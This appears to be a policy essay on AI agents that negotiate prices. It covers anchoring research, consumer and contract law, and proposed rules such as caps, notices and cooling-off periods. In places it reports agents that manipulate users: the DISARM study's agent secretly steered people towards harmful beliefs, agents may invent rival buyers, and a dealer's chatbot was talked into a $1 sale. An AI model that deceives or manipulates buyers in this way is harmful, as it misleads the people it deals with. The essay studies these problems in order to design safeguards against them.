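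Free-speech law limits what states can require. The Fashion Law's *Algorithmic Pricing on Notice* reports that a federal court upheld New York's pricing notice because it was "plainly factual". In November 2026 Governor Hochul vetoed a bill that would have made AI platforms warn users that the platforms' information might be inaccurate. Campbell reports that she thought the bill too broad and possibly unconstitutional (*NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, 2026). A limit on opening offers could meet similar objections, because the Supreme Court held in 2017 that a law about how shops communicate their prices regulates speech.

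### Federal moves against state AI laws

Federal law could override some of these state rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and calling for legislation to override many of them. The order also directed the FTC to explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws that make AI systems alter truthful outputs.

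An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. The order's argument about truthful outputs also fits pricing laws poorly, since a notice that personal data was used to set a price adds a true statement without altering any others. A broad act of Congress would be a greater threat, though much would depend on how it defined an AI law. New York's disclosure law applies to any automated process that follows rules, including software far simpler than a language model. Ordinary fraud law would probably survive even then. The federal government isn't uniformly opposed to pricing rules. Smalley reports that in October 2026 the FTC ordered nine companies, including Uber and Walmart, to answer questions about how they use personal data to set prices and pay.

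### Who answers for an agent's offer?

Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted in some form, a firm's computer program can make a binding contract with a person even if no one at the firm reviewed it. A federal law from 2000 also prevents courts from rejecting a contract just because software helped to form it, as long as the software's action is legally attributable to the firm.

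The same reasoning should apply to a private owner. If the bicycle's owner sets a limit of $700 and the agent sells for $650 by mistake, the buyer can probably insist on the sale because they had no way of knowing about the limit. AI sellers did go below their limits in simulations. The owner might want compensation from the agent's developer, but the developer's terms of service may rule that out.

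A firm may be able to cancel a sale if the price was a serious mistake. In 2001 California's Supreme Court considered the case of a car dealer that, because of a newspaper's error, had advertised a used Jaguar for $25,995 instead of $37,995. The court held that the customer had accepted a valid offer, but let the dealer cancel because it had made the mistake in good faith and would have suffered a large loss. Under California law, BMW Toronto might have made a similar argument about its chatbot's offer. A customer could answer that a firm that lets software make offers unsupervised has accepted the risk of such errors. Customers have a much weaker case if they know that the offer is absurd, as in 2023, when a man got a California dealer's chatbot to agree to sell a Chevrolet Tahoe for $1.

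Fraud normally requires the speaker to know that a statement is false or not to care whether it is true. If a language model invents a used price of 1,400, perhaps nobody at the shop knows that the price is false. The buyer may still be able to cancel the purchase, because contract law generally allows this when a buyer reasonably relied on a material misstatement, even an innocent one. To get damages as well, she may have to prove that the shop was careless, for example because it never checked what its agent told customers. A Utah statute prevents firms accused of breaking the state's consumer protection laws from defending themselves by saying that generative AI made the statement.

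## Possible rules and whether they would work

Existing law covers many lies about price and some personalised offers, but it mostly allows an honest opening price of $1,200 for the bicycle. A government, a marketplace or a developer could rely on existing law or add stricter rules. The table gives six options, written as rules for an agent that sells. An agent that buys would need corresponding rules.

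| Option | Rule | How to check compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful offers | The agent may open at any price but may not misstate a fact, including market prices, rival buyers and its own limit | Compare its messages with its instructions, search results and other chats |
| Notice | Before naming a price, the agent says that it is an AI and that the price is negotiable | Read a sample of first messages |
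| Supportable openings | The agent must have facts about the item, or prices of similar items, that support its opening | Ask for the record and see whether the prices are typical |
| No targeting of suggestible people | Nobody may set an opening using an estimate of how easily the person is swayed | Send matched buyers, or rerun old chats without the customer's data |
| Cap | An opening to a consumer may not exceed a reference figure by more than 20 per cent | Depends on the reference figure |
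| Second chance or help | The consumer can cancel within a set time, or gets a free agent as capable as the firm's | Inspect refunds, or test the two agents against each other |

### Permitting every truthful offer

This rule would let the agent selling the bicycle ask for $1,200 but not invent a buyer who is coming at six with $1,050. Inspectors could check most of the agent's compliance from its records.

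Lies about rivals can be worth a lot of money. In the truck experiment described earlier, increasing the price quoted in a tip about another customer by $5,000 raised the sale price by about $1,600. The rule also fits people's stated views, since survey respondents tolerated high opening offers much more than misrepresentation.

A rule about facts would not prevent anchoring. The seller in the camera example told no lies, and the buyer still overvalued the camera by $80. The rule also may not cover vague claims, such as when Claude Opus 4.6 called a price above the buyer's limit "a fair starting point".

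### Telling people that they can haggle

A notice would help people who don't realise that a price is negotiable, whether or not they anchor. Suppose a shop's agent quotes $950 for a bicycle and settles for $850 with anyone who objects. If six customers in ten don't know they can object, the average price is $910. If the notice halves that group, the average falls to $880. The shop might then open at $1,000, which would raise the average to $895, and the three in ten who still don't haggle would pay $50 more than before.

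A notice is much less likely to stop the number from influencing people who do haggle. Wilson and colleagues (1996) asked 408 students how many doctors their local phone book listed. Students who saw no other number guessed 219 on average. The rest first copied down an ID number and compared it with the number of doctors. Those told beforehand that the ID number would push their guesses up still guessed between 487 and 539. Those told, wrongly, that it would push their guesses down guessed 641. People evidently respond to a warning, but they can't tell how much to correct.

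Epley and Gilovich (2005), in *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring*, reported more hopeful results for warnings, but only for starting points that people think of themselves, and an opening offer comes from someone else. Smith and Norris (2019), in *Forewarning Does Not Increase Adjustment From Self-Generated Anchors*, repeated the test with about 600 people and found no consistent benefit from warnings, whether people thought of the anchor themselves or were given it. Röseler, Bögler and colleagues (2024) also found no effect of warnings in three replications with 657 people.

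Having money at stake may not protect buyers either. Wilson and colleagues offered dinner for two as a prize for the most accurate answer, and the prize did not reduce anchoring. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people, found that incentives had little or no effect. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* did find weaker anchoring in studies with incentives, but those studies may have differed in other ways too. The strongest contrary claim is the title of a 2022 study, *Anchors on prices of consumer goods only hold when decisions are hypothetical*. If that is generally true, much of the evidence in this area overstates the harm to real buyers. However, producers in de Haan and Linde's bargaining experiment played for real money, and random numbers still moved their prices.

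Mentioning AI in the notice could even backfire, because people in imagined sales stayed closer to an algorithm's offer than to a person's. Better wording would be "This is an opening offer, not an estimate of what the bicycle is worth."

### Arguing against the number

A more promising defence is to think of reasons why the price is wrong. *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000) tested this on 60 German car mechanics and dealers at their workplaces. An experimenter arrived with a ten-year-old Opel, supposedly to find out whether a dent was worth repairing. He told each expert that he thought the car should sell for either 2,800 or 5,000 marks, then asked for the expert's own estimate. Before asking half of the experts for their estimates, he mentioned that a friend disagreed with his figure and asked for arguments against it.

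| | He suggested 2,800 | He suggested 5,000 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate without counterarguments | 2,520 | 3,563 | 1,043 |
| Estimate after counterarguments | 2,783 | 3,130 | 347 |

Dividing each gap by the 2,200 marks between the two suggestions gives an anchoring index of 0.47 without counterarguments and 0.16 with them. These figures use averages instead of medians. If the same two-thirds reduction applied to the camera buyer, her error would fall from $80 to about $27. But each average comes from only 15 experts, so the true reduction could be much smaller.

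The metastudy also found that debiasing reduced anchoring, which makes the Opel result easier to believe. But its overall results fitted the selective accessibility account poorly, and Mussweiler and colleagues had tried the technique because of that theory. The technique may work for some other reason.

However, listing counterarguments pushes estimates in one direction and may not make them accurate. In a second experiment, 31 students estimated the chances of two political events after seeing either 20 or 80 per cent. Giving reasons why an event would not happen tended to lower their estimates whichever number they had seen. A buyer who lists a camera's faults after hearing a fair price might therefore undervalue it and miss a good deal.

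A regulator could require the seller's agent to ask "What might make this price too high?", but the seller would have a strong incentive to have it ask badly. A marketplace or an app on the buyer's phone could ask instead, with less of a conflict of interest.

### An interface that points out tactics

Software can also intervene during the conversation. Smith, Eslami and colleagues tested an interface that does this, called DISARM, in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (October 2026). They had 488 Americans ask an AI agent for advice on subjects such as managing money. The agent had secret instructions to steer each of them towards a harmful belief.

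About half of the participants used DISARM. After the agent's third reply, they saw a notice that the agent might be manipulative. Tags under its replies then named the kind of pressure it was using, and participants could click a tag to highlight the phrase and read an explanation of the tactic and its hidden aim. On a 100-point scale, people without DISARM moved 15.3 points towards the agent's goal, while people with it moved 3.3 points, or 78 per cent less.

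That is a far better result than the warnings achieved in the phone-book experiment, perhaps because DISARM revealed an aim people didn't know about. A bicycle buyer already knows the seller wants her money, and the number 1,200 contains no pushy phrase to highlight. Because every participant faced a manipulative agent, the experiment can't show whether the tags would also have put people off honest advice.

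DISARM also took its labels from a record that a shopper wouldn't see, in which the agent had to state its chosen tactic before writing each reply. When judging from the text alone, two people agreed only moderately with each other about the tactics, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them. A regulator could require firms to keep such records, but an agent that has learned from its profits to open at $1,200 may record nothing about anchoring.

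### Requiring reasons for the opening

If an agent were required to have good grounds for asking $1,200, the price would be more informative, and the weight the buyer gave it would be closer to what it deserved. No experiment cited here has tested such a rule in bargaining.

The rule would have to say which reasons count. "The owner would like 1,200" is true of almost any owner. An agent that searches a hundred listings can usually find three expensive ones, and a language model can write a plausible justification for nearly any figure. Inspectors would have to check whether the agent had its reasons before it chose the price, and whether its comparisons were typical. They could also run the test suggested earlier, which checks whether the agent's opening prices vary with quality.

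Giving reasons could make the anchor stronger. In the students' experiment, those who listed arguments for an event gave higher estimates than those who listed none, even when they had already seen the high number. A seller who explains that the battery is new and the brakes are excellent may raise a buyer's estimate in the same way. A better rule would make the agent show the median price of recent sales beside its own price, along with any faults it knows about. This would be easy for a shop that sells hundreds of bicycles, but a burden for someone selling their grandmother's clock.

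### Banning openings based on suggestibility

A ban on using suggestibility would place few limits on firms that bargain honestly. They could still open high, give discounts and use estimates of what people will pay. In the earlier example of a camera dealer, the ban would spare suggestible buyers the high opening and cost the dealer about $9 per negotiation, though with other numbers the dealer would open high for everyone. The benefit today may also be small, since no firm is publicly known to base its opening offers on suggestibility.

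The ban would have to cover stand-ins for suggestibility, such as the label "first-time buyer". An outside tester could check whether the agent uses them by sending it pairs of buyers who make identical requests for the same camera on the same day, except that one adds "this is my first camera" and the other adds "I've owned several".

A language model may quote different prices to identical customers, so the tester also needs to include pairs of identical customers. If the opening prices for identical customers have a standard deviation of $60, the tester needs about 140 conversations with each kind of buyer to reliably detect a $20 gap.

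The firm could still explain a clear gap by saying that beginners are willing to pay more. The tester should therefore use four kinds of buyer instead of two, with both beginners and experienced buyers stating either a high or a low budget. If the agent asks beginners for more than experienced buyers who state the same budget, the firm's explanation becomes harder to believe, though it could still be true.

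New test accounts have no purchase history, so this method would miss a firm that relies on stored profiles. An inspector with access to the agent could take a thousand old conversations and have the agent make each opening offer twice, once with the customer's profile and once without. Firms that already compare two versions of an agent in A/B tests, as the CMA suggests, should be able to run this check themselves.

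### The difficulty of a cap

Of the six options, only a cap on opening prices would directly forbid the $1,200 opening. More extreme anchors had larger effects in the metastudy, so lower openings should mean less anchoring. But it is hard to choose a figure to measure the opening against.

Suppose a rule barred the agent from opening more than 20 per cent above the lowest price the owner would accept. If that limit is $700, the agent can ask for at most $840. If sellers usually open at the maximum, the buyer can divide $840 by 1.2 to find the $700 limit and refuse to pay more. The owner could avoid this by giving the agent a false limit of $1,000. The agent could then open at $1,200, but if it obeyed the false limit, it would lose buyers willing to pay more than $700 but less than $1,000. To keep those buyers, the owner could lower the limit during the conversation, and an inspector would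 struggle to tell a planned reduction from a real change of mind.

A rule could limit the agent's opening price relative to the market price, which requires no private information. If similar bicycles sell for $850, a 20% limit would let the agent ask for up to $1,020. But a bicycle with a new battery might be worth $1,000, which would leave its owner almost no room to lower the price. The method works best for standard goods, whose prices buyers can look up anyway. A painting or the repair of a rare camera has no market price, and buyers need the most help with sales like these.

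A firm could also stop haggling. A bicycle shop that used to accept anything between $800 and $1,000 might post a fixed price of $950. Confident hagglers would pay more than before, timid ones would pay less, and a buyer with only $850 could no longer buy one. If the cap covered only offers made in a negotiation, the shop could instead post $1,200 on its website and have the agent offer private discounts, so the posted price would become the anchor. Preventing this would require limiting posted prices too, which is a price control.

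Even if firms obeyed a cap on opening prices, it might not lower final prices much. In Sweden, a 15 per cent rise in asking prices hardly changed what flats sold for, because buyers were bidding against each other. In a private chat, an agent that has to open lower can make up some of the difference by conceding more slowly.

A narrow cap looks more workable for dealers that buy used cars, because published guides give typical values. A rule could stop a dealer's agent from opening below 70 per cent of the guide value unless it recorded a specific fault. The pensioner with a $5,000 car would then get a first offer of at least $3,500 instead of $2,000. Dealers and sellers would argue about what counts as a fault, but the seller's possible loss is large enough to justify some disputes.

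### Time to cancel

A cooling-off period is easy to enforce, and EU law already provides one for most distance purchases. But it is unclear whether time alone weakens an anchor. In the metastudy, putting the number and the question on separate pages made little or no difference, though turning a page takes far less time than a cooling-off period. Waiting helps mainly because it lets the buyer look up other prices.

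She may not suspect she overpaid, but a message the next day showing what similar bicycles recently sold for would give her a reason to check. If she could cancel before the shop sends the bicycle, she would also avoid the return postage, which used up most of her savings in the earlier EU example.

Sellers would bear the cost of the delay. Some buyers would reserve three bicycles and keep only one, and sellers might raise their prices to cover the lost time. A dealer who bought a car could not resell it until the period ended, which seems reasonable for three days but expensive for 14.

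### Would buyers' agents cancel the problem?

If every buyer had an agent as good as the seller's, no person would have to face the opening offer, and reasoning models seem to resist anchors better than other models do. But people may not use such an agent fully. Zhu and colleagues had people trade chips in groups of three with help from the same model in three forms, which suggested moves, commented on the person's own moves, or took over the turn. The form that suggested moves was preferred by 44 per cent of people, and the one that took over by 19 per cent. Yet only the one that took over significantly raised the group's total gains, because people changed or ignored good suggestions from the other two.

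Equality is also unlikely without a rule. In the tournament between AI models, GPT-4.1 did about half as well when buying from o3 as when buying from a copy of itself. On the bicycle's $300 surplus, that means gaining $60 instead of $117. A buyer with a weak agent may still do better than she would alone, but no experiment here has tested consumers with unequal agents against a firm's agent.

People without a strong agent could be worse off because other people have one. Suppose a shop needs an average of $850 per bicycle to cover its costs. Half of its customers have strong agents and pay $800, and the other half pay $900. If the share with strong agents rises to 80 per cent, the average falls to $820, and the shop has to charge everyone $30 more. Customers without strong agents then pay $930, even though they bargain as well as before, because fewer customers are left to share the higher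 price.

A rule that gives consumers an agent of equal ability would reduce this gap. A tester could check whether the two agents are equally able by having them bargain over a thousand simulated sales and then swap roles. The firm's agent might still have better data, however. Someone would also have to pay for the consumer's agent, and although the firm is the obvious candidate, it would be a bad choice to run the agent.

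A cheaper way to help would be a tool that looks up recent sales and suggests a target price before the chat begins. Looking up prices probably depends less on having the strongest model than bargaining does.

### What developers can do

Rules set by AI developers can apply to private sales as well as sales by firms. Two of the largest developers already publish policies relevant to manipulation.

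Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) says Claude should help the people it works for without acting deceptively or unethically. It rules out persuasion that exploits psychological weaknesses or biases, and it doesn't let businesses turn Claude against its users. When Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side but not represent that side's interests. On the natural reading, Claude may ask for $1,200 to leave the owner room to come down, but not to distort the buyer's judgment. A tester would have trouble telling which motive Claude had, because the message could be the same in both cases.

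OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. According to the summary in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one value is to strengthen people's ability to understand and choose for themselves, and another is to attend to the circumstances of those affected. Both count against anchoring a confused customer. But the foundational value is faithfulness to what people want from the model, and developers direct their own applications within OpenAI's limits. A shop that wants its agent to bargain hard can also appeal to faithfulness.

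These broad principles are difficult to apply to ambitious opening offers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model how to handle hard cases. A useful example would be a shop that tells its agent to open at $1,200 with a customer who has just asked what a used bicycle normally costs. The agent could make the offer without presenting $1,200 as the normal price.

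Developers could also test whether an agent exploits anchoring before releasing it, by giving it only a profit goal and recording how high its opening price is, what reasons it gives, and whether it quotes higher prices to customers who sound unsure. Publishing the results would let marketplaces and firms compare models, but it would not stop a firm from choosing the model that opens highest or setting the opening price with separate software.
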